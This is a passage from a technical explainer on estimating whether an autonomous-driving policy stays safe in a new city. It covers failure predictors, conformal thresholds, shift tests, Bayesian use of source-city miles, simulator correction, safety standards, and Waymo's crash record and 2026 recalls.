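N is the number of environments. The predictor's weights come from a probability distribution, and KL measures how much training on these N environments changed that distribution. With N = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and KL = 50, the last term is 5.5 percentage points.

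Total error can be misleading when failures are rare. In a simple example by Farid and colleagues, the predictor with the lowest total error never predicts failure if failures make up 12.5 per cent of runs or less. If a driving policy failed on one drive in a thousand, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be wrong on only 0.1 per cent of drives. The team therefore also gives separate bounds for missed failures and false alarms. The bound for missed failures depends on how many failures the training data contain, so a company would need many failed drives, most of which would have to be simulated.

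In one experiment, a drone flew among obstacles and the predictor had to warn of a collision half a second ahead, the time the drone needs to stop. The error was guaranteed to be at most 12.8 per cent, and the measured error in simulation was 10.1 per cent. When some obstacles were hidden behind others, the guaranteed limit was 15.4 per cent and the measured error was 12.5 per cent. In 30 flights with a real drone, the predictor caught all 11 collisions and raised three false alarms. With only 11 collisions, the true miss rate could still be as high as 24 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

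The guarantee assumes that the new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments. This assumption may be reasonable for randomly placed obstacles, but the guarantee doesn't cover a predictor trained on Boston drives and used in Singapore.

### Conformal thresholds in a new city

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for any score and needs fewer calibration runs. Suppose the company has n held-out drives that the policy completed safely. Because frames from the same drive are related, it records only the highest score from each drive. It then sorts these n scores and sets

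threshold = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score

where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm during a drive and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 199 drives and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 190th smallest score.

The guarantee requires the new drive to be exchangeable with the calibration drives, meaning that every order of the 200 scores is equally likely. The new drive's score is then equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent.

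This figure is an average over possible sets of calibration drives, as Farid and colleagues point out, but a company has only one set. With 199 drives, the actual false alarm rate for its threshold will usually be between about 2 and 8 per cent.

Moving the policy from Boston to Singapore breaks exchangeability, so the false alarm rate can change. Suppose the Boston scores are normally distributed and the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above their mean, which gives a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. If unfamiliar buildings and trees raise every score by one standard deviation, the rate rises to 26 per cent. If emptier roads lower every score by one standard deviation, the rate falls to 0.4 per cent, but the monitor will probably also miss more dangerous situations.

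Recalibrating on Singapore drives can restore the false alarm rate, but it may hide the problem the monitor should detect. If the company uses unlabelled recordings, the monitor will classify whatever is common in them as normal, including unmarked streets where the policy would keep right. Before recalibrating, the company has to use drives with known outcomes to learn which Singapore drives the policy can handle.

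A low false alarm rate also doesn't limit the number of missed failures. To limit missed failures to 5 per cent, the company would have to calibrate on scores from at least 19 failed drives, and the guarantee would again cover only failures exchangeable with the ones used for calibration.

### Responding to an alarm

After an alarm, the vehicle can slow down, ask a person to take over, stop, or switch to another policy. The right choice depends on how much warning there is, since a person who hasn't been watching the road can't take over in one second. Stopping in a fast lane may be more dangerous than continuing.

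*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system for closed-loop driving that checks plans instead of measuring how unfamiliar the input is. A rule-based verifier checks each plan from the normal policy. If no plan passes, a recovery policy generates and revises a new one. This can catch a collision course even in a familiar scene, but the rules and the recovery policy must suit the city. For example, a verifier with no rule about which side of the road to use could approve driving on the right in Singapore, where traffic keeps left.

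*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a monitor for vision-language-action models that compares the planned path with the manoeuvre the model has described in words. A mismatch is a reason for concern, but a match is weak evidence of safety because the description and the path can both be wrong. For example, a model trained in Boston could describe keeping right and then do so in a country where traffic keeps left.

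Uncertainty can also influence control directly, without a separate alarm. In *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026) combine an estimate of observation noise with the disagreement among several critics, which are networks that predict future reward. During training, they use the combined signal to give less weight to poorly observed road users, reward the policy for reaching well-observed states, and make its actions less random when uncertainty is high. They also match the uncertainty statistics between the source and target domains.

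The policy was trained in one CARLA town, in heavy rain and fog at night, and tested in two others. In Town05, without further training, its success rate was 100 per cent, compared with 91.2 per cent in the training town, but it covered almost the same share of the route distance in both (94.6 and 94.1 per cent). A policy is unlikely to improve merely by moving, so the Town05 routes were probably easier. In Town02, the full transfer method succeeded on 85.0 per cent of routes, compared with 72.1 and 80.3 per cent for two other versions.

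Removing the critics' disagreement raised collisions from 0.006 to 0.009 per kilometre. Over 1,000 kilometres, that is nine collisions instead of six, a difference that could easily be chance. Less random actions are also no safer if the policy's preferred action is wrong. The critics run only during training, so the vehicle can't use their disagreement to detect unfamiliar situations on the road.

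## Updating the estimate with supervised trial drives

Trial drives in Singapore let the company observe how the policy performs in the target domain, including failures whose causes a per-frame monitor can't detect. Because trials are short and serious failures are rare, the company has to work out how much a few weeks of driving should change its estimate.

The company first has to define an event. Safety drivers prevent many of the crashes the policy would have caused, so a trial without crashes is evidence about the policy and the driver together. To learn about the policy alone, the company should count every intervention that prevented a crash as an event. It should also spread the trial over the roads, weather and hours of the operational design domain in proportion to their expected use, because driving on quiet mornings provides little evidence about how the policy will perform on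 rainy Friday nights.

### What a trial without events can show

If an event has the same probability p on every mile, independently of the other miles, the chance of no events in n miles is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For rare events,

upper limit ≈ 3/n

because ln 0.05 is about −3. After 20,000 miles without an event, the limit is 150 events per million miles.

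In the best-known application, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate a rate of at most 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles (the figure is quoted from their report in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*). Demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence would take 275 million miles without a fatality, or about 12 and a half years for a hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night. A single fatality would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about fatalities and injuries. The claim of fewer than one injury crash in ten million kilometres would likewise take 30 million kilometres without an injury crash.

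The rule assumes a constant event rate and independent miles. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) that software updates and changing surroundings can violate both assumptions, though the result may still be a useful approximation.

Trial drives are more informative about common events than rare ones. If safety drivers prevent four crashes in 20,000 miles, the estimated rate is 200 per million miles and the 95 per cent upper limit is about 460. Interventions of all kinds are even more common, but their relation to crashes is uncertain. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes that relation as a major concern for anyone using such indicators. The relation may also differ between Boston and Singapore, since a nervous safety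 driver in unfamiliar traffic will probably take over sooner.

### Testing whether the policy does worse

A trial that is too short to estimate a crash rate may still show that the policy performs worse than it did in the source domain. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, designed a test for this. It uses the cost of each run, a number between 0 and 1. For a driving policy, the cost could be 1 if the safety driver has to take over on a set route and 0 otherwise. The test has three steps:

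1. Train the policy on m environments drawn at random from the source domain, and compute an upper limit B on its expected cost there:

   B = average training cost + √( (D + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)) / 2m )

Like KL in the earlier limit on a failure predictor's error, D measures how much training changed the distribution of the weights. The limit, called a PAC-Bayes bound, holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The method then runs the policy n times in the target domain, computes its average cost C, and declares a harmful shift if C − √( ln(1/δ′) / 2n ) is greater than B.

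The square root in step 3 is a Hoeffding margin, which allows for chance variation in the n target runs. The probability of a false declaration is at most δ + δ′.

Suppose B is 0.15 with δ = 0.01, and the company makes 20 trial runs with δ′ = 0.04, for 95 per cent confidence overall. The margin is 0.28, so the average cost has to exceed 0.43, which requires at least 9 failures in 20 runs. Hoeffding's margin is cautious because it holds for any cost between 0 and 1. If every run simply passes or fails, an exact binomial calculation requires only 7.

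Farid and colleagues first tried the method on a robot arm that had learned to grasp 500 simulated mugs. They report a bound of 0.1 with δ = 0.01. The formula above gives at least 0.14 for 500 environments, so they may have used a tighter version. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, the test detected a shift after four bowls in simulation and three with the real arm. It detected no shift for mugs in familiar positions.

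In the second experiment, a drone used depth images to fly between obstacles. The team compared their cost-based test with two detectors that use only the network's outputs. In one set of simulated environments, the obstacles were arranged differently but the drone's expected cost hardly changed. The two output-based detectors flagged 100 and 98.6 per cent of these test sets, while the cost-based test flagged 0.1 per cent. On the real drone, the cost-based test detected a strong wind from a fan, which doesn't appear in a depth image. A driving company could detect dynamics shift in the same way if the shift caused failures during the trial.

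### Why no alarm is weak evidence

In the example with 20 trial runs, suppose the policy's true failure rate in Singapore is 30 per cent, twice the source limit. Using Hoeffding's margin, the company would detect this only if the policy failed at least 9 times, so it would miss the increase 89 per cent of the time. The exact calculation would reduce that to 61 per cent. With Hoeffding's margin, the company would need about 72 runs for an even chance of detecting the increase.

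In a similar case from the drone experiment, Farid and colleagues flew ten trials with smaller gaps between obstacles, which they classed as harder. The test reached a confidence of 81 per cent, below the 95 per cent needed to declare a shift.

The method uses a separate test to declare that the target is no harder than the source. The average target cost plus the margin must not exceed a lower limit on the source cost. With 20 runs and the same margin of 0.28, even a perfect trial can't meet this condition unless the policy fails at least 28 per cent of the time in the source environment. If the lower limit were 5 per cent, the company would need about 644 runs without a failure. The correct result for most short trials of a good policy is therefore "unknown".

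The company also has to fix the number of runs in advance. If it repeats the calculation after every run and stops at the first alarm, the probability of a false alarm can exceed δ + δ′.

### Giving source miles less weight

A company with millions of miles in Boston may want to use them when it estimates the event rate in Singapore. One way is to count each Boston mile as a fraction w of a Singapore mile. Statisticians call this a power prior, because it raises the probability of the Boston data to the power w.

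Suppose the policy had 2 events in 10 million miles in Boston and none in 0.2 million miles in Singapore. The calculation starts from a Gamma(0.5, 0) prior for the event rate, which acts like half an event in no miles. The estimated rate is then

(0.5 + 2w + 0) / (10w + 0.2) events per million miles

| Source weight w | Total miles counted (millions) | Estimated rate per million miles | 95% upper limit |
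|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.58 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 1.73 | 6.6 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 2.50 | 9.6 |

The choice of w changes the estimate by a factor of ten, although the driving record is the same in every row. With w = 0.01, almost all of the estimate comes from the starting half-event. Starting with one whole event would raise the estimate from 1.73 to 3.4.

The Singapore miles do little to correct a bad choice of w. If the true rate there were 5 events per million miles, 25 times the rate observed in Boston, the company would still have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no events in 0.2 million miles.

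Bishop and colleagues give no rule for setting the weight w from a similarity score. Their method requires past and future driving to have the same distribution of every characteristic that might affect whether a mishap occurs, such as vehicle positions and visibility. For example, they warn against using summer driving to predict safety in winter. An image-based score could give a weight close to 1 for two cities with nearly identical streets but traffic on opposite sides of the road, even though the source record would be most misleading in that case.

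Even a well-chosen w can't represent a known disadvantage, because the Boston record implies a rate of 0.2 events per million miles at any weight. If the company expects the policy to do worse on Singapore's unmarked streets, it has to model a higher rate there explicitly.

A company could try to calibrate w on cities where it has already driven. It would treat each city as new, find the weight that would have best predicted the events there, and check whether those weights rise with similarity. Most cities would have few events or none, so many weights would fit almost equally well. The company would therefore need a lot of cities to find a reliable relationship.

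Bishop and colleagues describe another way to reuse an earlier record. If a company can show convincingly that a change doesn't make the vehicle less safe, it can count the old miles in full, and any resulting error will make the estimate too pessimistic. They apply this argument to software updates and changes in the environment. It might justify moving a policy from central Boston to a quieter district with the same rules, but it would be very hard to defend for Singapore, where traffic drives on the other side of the road.

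### Conservative Bayesian inference

A standard Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior distribution for the event rate, and few engineers could defend every detail of one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few features of the prior, then uses whichever distribution with those features gives the most pessimistic prediction.

In the simplest version, the company states only the probability P that the policy will never cause a mishap in the given conditions. Suppose it can justify P = 0.92 for Singapore and then completes 50,000 trial miles without one. If the policy does have a dangerous fault, the worst case is a rate high enough to cause trouble later but low enough to make a clean trial plausible. Here that rate is about 7.4 mishaps per million miles, and the calculation goes as follows:

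- A faulty policy would have a 69 per cent chance of a clean trial. After the trial, the probability of a fault has therefore fallen from 8 to 5.7 per cent.
- Over the next 250,000 miles, a faulty policy would have an 84 per cent chance of at least one mishap.
- The overall chance of a mishap in those miles is 0.057 × 0.84, or about 4.8 per cent.

The company can therefore be 95 per cent confident that no mishap will occur in a distance five times what it has already driven. Bishop and colleagues call this distance the confidence horizon.

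Most of that confidence comes from the prior. By the zero-event rule, the same trial is compatible with up to 60 mishaps per million miles, which would mean 15 in the next 250,000 miles. For 95 per cent confidence over the next 50,000 miles, P would have to be 0.82. For the same confidence over 100 times the distance already driven, P would have to be about 0.95, so the trial would add almost nothing to the prior.

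Prior confidence also gives only limited help with claims about fatality rates. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation in which it reduces the 275 million miles to 69 million. The calculation assumes that the company is already 90 per cent sure its vehicles are 100 times safer than the target, and the 69 million miles raise its confidence in meeting the target only to 95 per cent.

They don't expect anyone to have substantial confidence that a complex vehicle on public roads will never cause a mishap. The company can instead state a probability that the mishap rate is below some very small limit. Over a short enough period, a rate below that limit adds almost nothing to the risk, so the same calculation is approximately right. However, the company still has to justify the probability for Singapore, and it can't get that probability directly from a small domain distance or a high predicted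 target score.

### Expanding the fleet in stages

The confidence horizon gives a developer a rule for expanding gradually. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a developer has 80 per cent confidence that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres. If it wants a 90 per cent chance of no accident in the next stage, it can drive up to three times as far as it has already driven. It can run one vehicle for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. After 13 vehicle-months without an accident, it can run the nine vehicles for another 4.3 months. At 10,000 kilometres per vehicle per month, the approximation is good for roughly the first 100 vehicle-months, during which an accident rate at the assumed limit would add only about 1 per cent to the risk.

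A growing fleet uses up the horizon faster. If the permitted future distance is k times the past distance and vehicles enter service at a constant rate, the horizon in calendar time is

(√(k + 1) − 1) × time since the growth began

With k = 5, one year of driving supports about another year and a half, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. In a second example, a developer runs five vehicles in a restricted environment for two years and then adds ten a month. The horizon falls from ten years to ten months when the expansion starts. If the developer adds only three vehicles a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

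The method requires that the policy, the vehicle and the driving conditions stay the same from one stage to the next, so a company that adds a district or retrains the policy can't simply carry the horizon over. A single mishap also removes all the confidence that this version of the method provides, because it disproves the assumption that the policy has no dangerous fault. That is reasonable early in a trial, when an acceptably safe policy should have no mishaps, but too severe for a large fleet, which will eventually have mishaps even if the policy is as safe as required.

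### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

A simulator can run thousands of Singapore routes, but its results may be consistently too good or too bad. The company can measure this bias by driving some of the same routes for real. Prediction-powered inference uses these pairs to correct the larger set of simulated results:

estimate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

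Suppose the policy completes 90 per cent of 2,000 simulated routes. The company drives 50 other routes both in the simulator and in Singapore, and the policy completes 46 of them in the simulator and 41 on the road. The completion rate on these routes is 10 percentage points lower on the road, so the corrected estimate is 80 per cent. The 50 real drives alone give an estimate of 82 per cent.

The corrected estimate is more precise than the real drives alone only if the simulator predicts the results of individual routes well enough. Suppose the policy failed on the road in all four cases where it failed in the simulator, and in five others. The standard error would be 4.3 points, compared with 5.4 for the real drives alone. The totals would still be four failures in the simulator and nine on the road if the policy completed seven routes only in the simulator and two only on the road. But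 the standard error would then be 5.9 points, and the company would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply this idea to robot arms in a method called SureSim. They recreated each real test in a simulator, with the same object, starting position and random seed, and averaged the simulated results over slightly different starting positions. In a test with 60 pairs and up to 700 extra simulations, a policy's real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. The width of the 90 per cent confidence interval for its average real score fell from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved over a quarter of the real trials. In another test, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulations saved no real trials.

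*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to driving that also adjusts how much influence the simulator has. If real and simulated results have correlation ρ, unlimited simulation can reduce the variance of the estimate to 1 − ρ² of its original value. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the number of real drives needed by at most a quarter, and a nine-tenths reduction would require a correlation of about 0.95.

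Researchers compared 138 real drives through intersections with simulated versions of the same episodes, then added 781 more simulated episodes. Their estimate of the average closest distance to another vehicle was as precise as one from 807 real drives. This large gain in precision depended on a correlation above 0.9 between the real and simulated results, which came from a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. A simulator built only from a map of Singapore would probably predict individual drives much less accurately.

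Luo and colleagues also used open-loop tests, which are easier to run, to improve estimates of closed-loop results in nuPlan. In scenes near long vehicles, open-loop and closed-loop measurements of the average distance from the recorded path had a correlation of 0.79. With 1,669 extra open-loop results, 350 closed-loop runs gave the same precision as 715 would have given alone.

Badithela and colleagues object that this method can't guarantee the stated confidence level with a limited number of pairs. In their simulated comparison, the method's intervals contained the true average less often as they added simulations. SureSim guarantees the stated level if the tests are a random sample of the conditions the company cares about. Both methods need such a sample, but test fleets often don't provide one because, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, engineers tend to collect interesting or dangerous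 scenes.

Rare crashes are still difficult to account for with paired trials. Suppose the company makes 1,000 paired drives and sees no crashes, real or simulated. The average correction is then zero, but by the zero-event rule, up to 0.3 per cent of real drives (one in 333) could still end in a crash that the simulator misses. Even a million more simulated drives wouldn't lower that limit.

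## Using the estimates in a release decision

After trial drives, a company has a domain distance, a predicted target score, a record of the monitor's alarms and perhaps a few thousand miles on real roads. No accepted formula combines these into one probability that the policy is safe. Engineers instead use them as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use.

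The argument starts from a claim, for example that version 12 of the policy will cause fewer than one injury crash in ten million kilometres on a city's main roads by day. Engineers divide the claim into smaller ones that evidence can support or refute. For a new city, the company would have to argue at least that:

- its description of the ODD includes the conditions the vehicle will meet there
- the policy acts safely in the hazardous situations the company knows about
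- situations nobody has thought of will rarely cause harm
- the company will notice and respond quickly if it is wrong about any of this.

Maps, traffic rules and domain distances help describe the ODD. Engineers following the University of York's guidance also start with the operational domain, defining and validating a model of it before they turn to scenarios. Edited images and closed-loop tests cover known hazards, while trial drives and unexplained alarms give some idea of what the company has missed. A small domain distance helps only indirectly, by supporting the assumption that results from Boston are relevant in the new city, and one changed traffic rule can invalidate that assumption.

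### What the standards ask about new conditions

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), concerns harm that a vehicle can cause when none of its parts has failed. One possible cause is an incomplete specification. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the system can't process properly because the specification leaves it out. A policy could easily encounter such a sign in a new city.

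The standard has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios, and each includes an estimate of the remaining risk. These evaluations are followed by a recommendation on release and then by observation of the vehicles in service. The developer needs an acceptance criterion, such as one accident per X kilometres, and a validation target, such as a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. ISO notes that the validation target depends on the market and the operational scenarios, so a company can't assume its target for Boston is right for Singapore.

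ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), sets out a taxonomy of operating conditions and a format for defining the ODD. A company that describes Boston and Singapore in this format can list the conditions that Singapore adds. But the standard does not cover basic procedures for testing those conditions or requirements for monitoring them, so a correctly written ODD is not evidence that the policy can drive in it.

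UL 4600 covers the safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as specific to an application and environment, so one written for Boston doesn't cover Singapore. The developer must argue credibly that the vehicle will detect and classify relevant objects within the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), but UL doesn't prescribe the sensors. UL describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects design teams to extend its lists of topics to suit their ODD.

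ISO's and UL's descriptions of these standards don't list a similarity score as accepted evidence. Because UL 4600 leaves the choice of evidence open, a company could probably include one, but it would have to explain why a small distance implies safe driving. Outsiders might never see that explanation because, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an assessment report gives the degree of conformity with the standard but not the contents of the safety case.

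### A worked decision

Suppose the company wants to move its Boston policy to an American city that looks much like Boston. In Boston, drivers may turn right at a red light unless a sign forbids it. In the new city, they may do so only if a sign allows it. The table gives invented results.

| Evidence | Result | Effect a bad result can have |
|---|---|---|
| Visual distance | 1.2 times the distance between two districts of Boston | Narrow the ODD |
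| Changed traffic rule | In 34 of 40 recordings of local drivers waiting at a red light, the policy plans to turn right illegally | Stop the release |
| Predicted target score | 95% of routes completed without a violation, against a required 90%; similar predictions for other cities missed by 4 points on average | Stop the release |
| Monitor | 20 alarms in 200 hours, 14 of them in one tunnel; no alarm at any of the 34 illegal turns | Narrow the ODD |
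| Trial drives | 4,000 miles, all by day and nearly all dry; no crash, but the safety driver prevented one during a right turn on red | Stop the release or narrow the ODD |

Because of the illegal turns, the company can't release this version in the proposed ODD. It can retrain the policy, but the 4,000 miles would then be much weaker evidence. It can also limit the vehicle to routes without right turns at traffic lights. That would keep the existing evidence relevant, but the restriction would have to hold even when a closed road forces a detour.

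The visual distance, the monitor and the predicted score all failed to detect this concept shift. The predictions had small errors in the other cities used to test them, but those cities all had Boston's rule, so these tests could not have revealed the problem.

A larger visual distance at night would be a reason to exclude night driving or test it separately, but it wouldn't show that the policy drives badly in the dark. The alarms in the tunnel are a reason to exclude the tunnel until engineers know what causes them. A low predicted score could stop the release because it concerns driving performance across the whole ODD. The company would then have to find the cause or propose a smaller ODD and make a new prediction.

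With one prevented crash in 4,000 miles, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 1,190 such events per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives a rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in four American cities. The trial can't rule out a rate almost 300 times as high as the human one, although some of the prevented crashes might have been too minor to report. Showing a rate below the human one would take about 740,000 miles without an event.

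On this evidence, the company should exclude night driving, heavy rain, the tunnel and right turns at traffic lights, and keep the safety driver in the car. The strongest additional support for a release would be a long driverless record of the same version in Boston, together with a convincing argument that the smaller ODD is no harder. Even then, the company should start with a few vehicles.

### Releasing too early or too late

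A wrongful release exposes people to a dangerous policy, while a wrongful delay leaves them with human drivers who may be more dangerous. Teoh and colleagues found 1.49 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.28 for driverless Waymos. Suppose a new policy is either as safe as those Waymos or three times as dangerous as human drivers, and every mile it drives replaces a human one. Per million miles, delaying a good policy would then cost 1.21 injury crashes, and releasing a bad one would cost 2.98. If p is the probability that the policy is bad, releasing it leads to fewer expected injury crashes when

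2.98p < 1.21(1 − p)

which means when p is below 29 per cent.

That threshold is probably too generous. Robotaxi miles may add to human driving instead of replacing it, and Teoh and colleagues warn that the extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit. The injury rates also favour Waymo because 31 of its 64 vehicles in the crashes they counted were empty. A serious crash can also affect more than the people it injures. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes, one involving Uber in 2018 and a later one involving Cruise, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes.

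Delaying the release of a good policy postpones its benefits. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the association of US state highway safety offices complains that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting human drivers' record. A small first stage reduces the harm from releasing a bad policy while still providing some of the benefits of a good one. In the example, a bad policy would cause about 0.03 extra injury crashes in its first 10,000 miles. That distance would probably reveal only the policy's common faults, so the company would need other evidence about the rare ones before it added vehicles.

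### How Waymo expands

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company prepares its driving system for snow, using an approach it says it has already applied to rain, fog and sandstorms. Its engineers first collected driving data over tens of thousands of miles in snowy places such as Upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, to learn how conditions vary from a light dusting to a whiteout. They then built functions meant to work in any city, such as telling snow, slush and ice apart and slowing down when grip is low.

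Waymo tests its system on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. On the closed courses, it can deliberately cause a dynamics shift, such as a loss of grip on ice. It then opens service with rules about the local conditions in which vehicles may operate. Waymo gives no pass mark or failure rate for any of these steps, and no similarity score between places, so outsiders can't judge how much evidence it requires.

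Waymo's vehicles drove 70,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in 2022, 2.46 million in 2023 and 13.5 million in 2024, according to company figures that Teoh and colleagues use. The first 70,000 miles alone could hardly have justified driving 35 times as many the next year, so Waymo presumably also relied on supervised drives, simulation and its longer record in Phoenix.

Waymo has also added road types and vehicles in stages. Its driverless cars stayed off freeways from 2021 through 2024. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that the company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In 2026, it introduced a new vehicle, the Ojai, with free rides for selected customers in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles*. Waymo already served all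 three cities, so it could test the new vehicle without also changing the city.

### Flooded roads and closed freeways

Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes an empty Waymo that came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away but nobody was hurt. Sixteen days earlier, people had to pull another empty Waymo out of high water, according to Traffic Technology Today.

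Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect. It didn't attribute the failure to San Antonio. An alarm for unfamiliar input might not have helped much, because the car had already detected the water and the problem was how it responded.

As a temporary remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD on the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes to keep its vehicles away from fast roads with a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. Later that month, Waymo paused its service in Atlanta because of flooding and in Dallas and Houston because of severe weather, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*.

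Waymo stopped its freeway service at the same time because of construction zones. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six events in Phoenix in April in which vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the vehicles' response to closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

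Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June and began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Public freeway rides started to return on 29 July, first in Phoenix.

These failures happened in two of the areas Waymo knew best: Phoenix, where its public service began in 2020, and San Francisco, where it began in 2022. Comparing either city with the places where Waymo already drove would have given no warning. Waymo doesn't say whether limited freeway experience contributed, but the failures show why a company should assess a new type of road separately, even in a familiar city.

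According to SFist (2026), Waymo said its vehicles safely pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, the 13 events between 11 April and 18 May would be about one in 29,000 passages. If most passages were on ordinary streets, the failure rate on freeways could be far higher.

### Waymo's crash record and what it supports

Teoh and colleagues compared driverless Waymos with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. In those years, companies had to report even very minor contacts involving automated vehicles, but people left many crashes unreported. The team therefore read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They also counted uncertain cases, which makes the comparison less favourable to Waymo.

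| City | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

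Waymo's overall crash rate is 0.32 times the human rate (95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.40). The comparison isn't exact, because the human figures cover whole urban areas and Waymo served only parts of them. But a difference this large is hard to explain by chance, and two earlier studies with other data found reductions of 55 and 64 per cent. Teoh and colleagues conclude that Waymo has maintained its level of safety while its technology and operational design domain have changed. This is the best argument for further expansion, especially to surface streets like those in the study.

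The figures are much weaker evidence about a particular new city. Two crashes in Austin are consistent with a rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to future locations. The study also excludes freeways and ends before the floods and construction failures of 2026.

A serious local hazard can also be hard to detect in an average crash rate. Suppose one mile in 100,000 is on a flooded fast road, and a vehicle crashes on 1 per cent of those miles. This would add only 0.1 crashes per million miles, or five to the 64 in the study, which is well within chance variation. In a city with ten times as much flooding, the same risk would add one crash per million miles and raise Waymo's average rate by nearly 80 per cent. The total would still be below the human average, even though vehicles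 would be in great danger on the flooded roads.

A larger fleet is more likely to encounter rare hazards. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles keep meeting unexpected situations as the company expands to 15 US cities. A fault in shared software can also affect many vehicles at once, as it did when seven entered the same kind of closed lane in one day.

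Waymo's record therefore justifies more confidence in adding similar streets than in adding freeways or flood-prone roads, which need their own tests and operating limits. Regulators would also need better data to check each expansion. Companies don't have to publish their mileage, and Waymo was the only one whose figures let Teoh and colleagues calculate a crash rate. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but warns that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.
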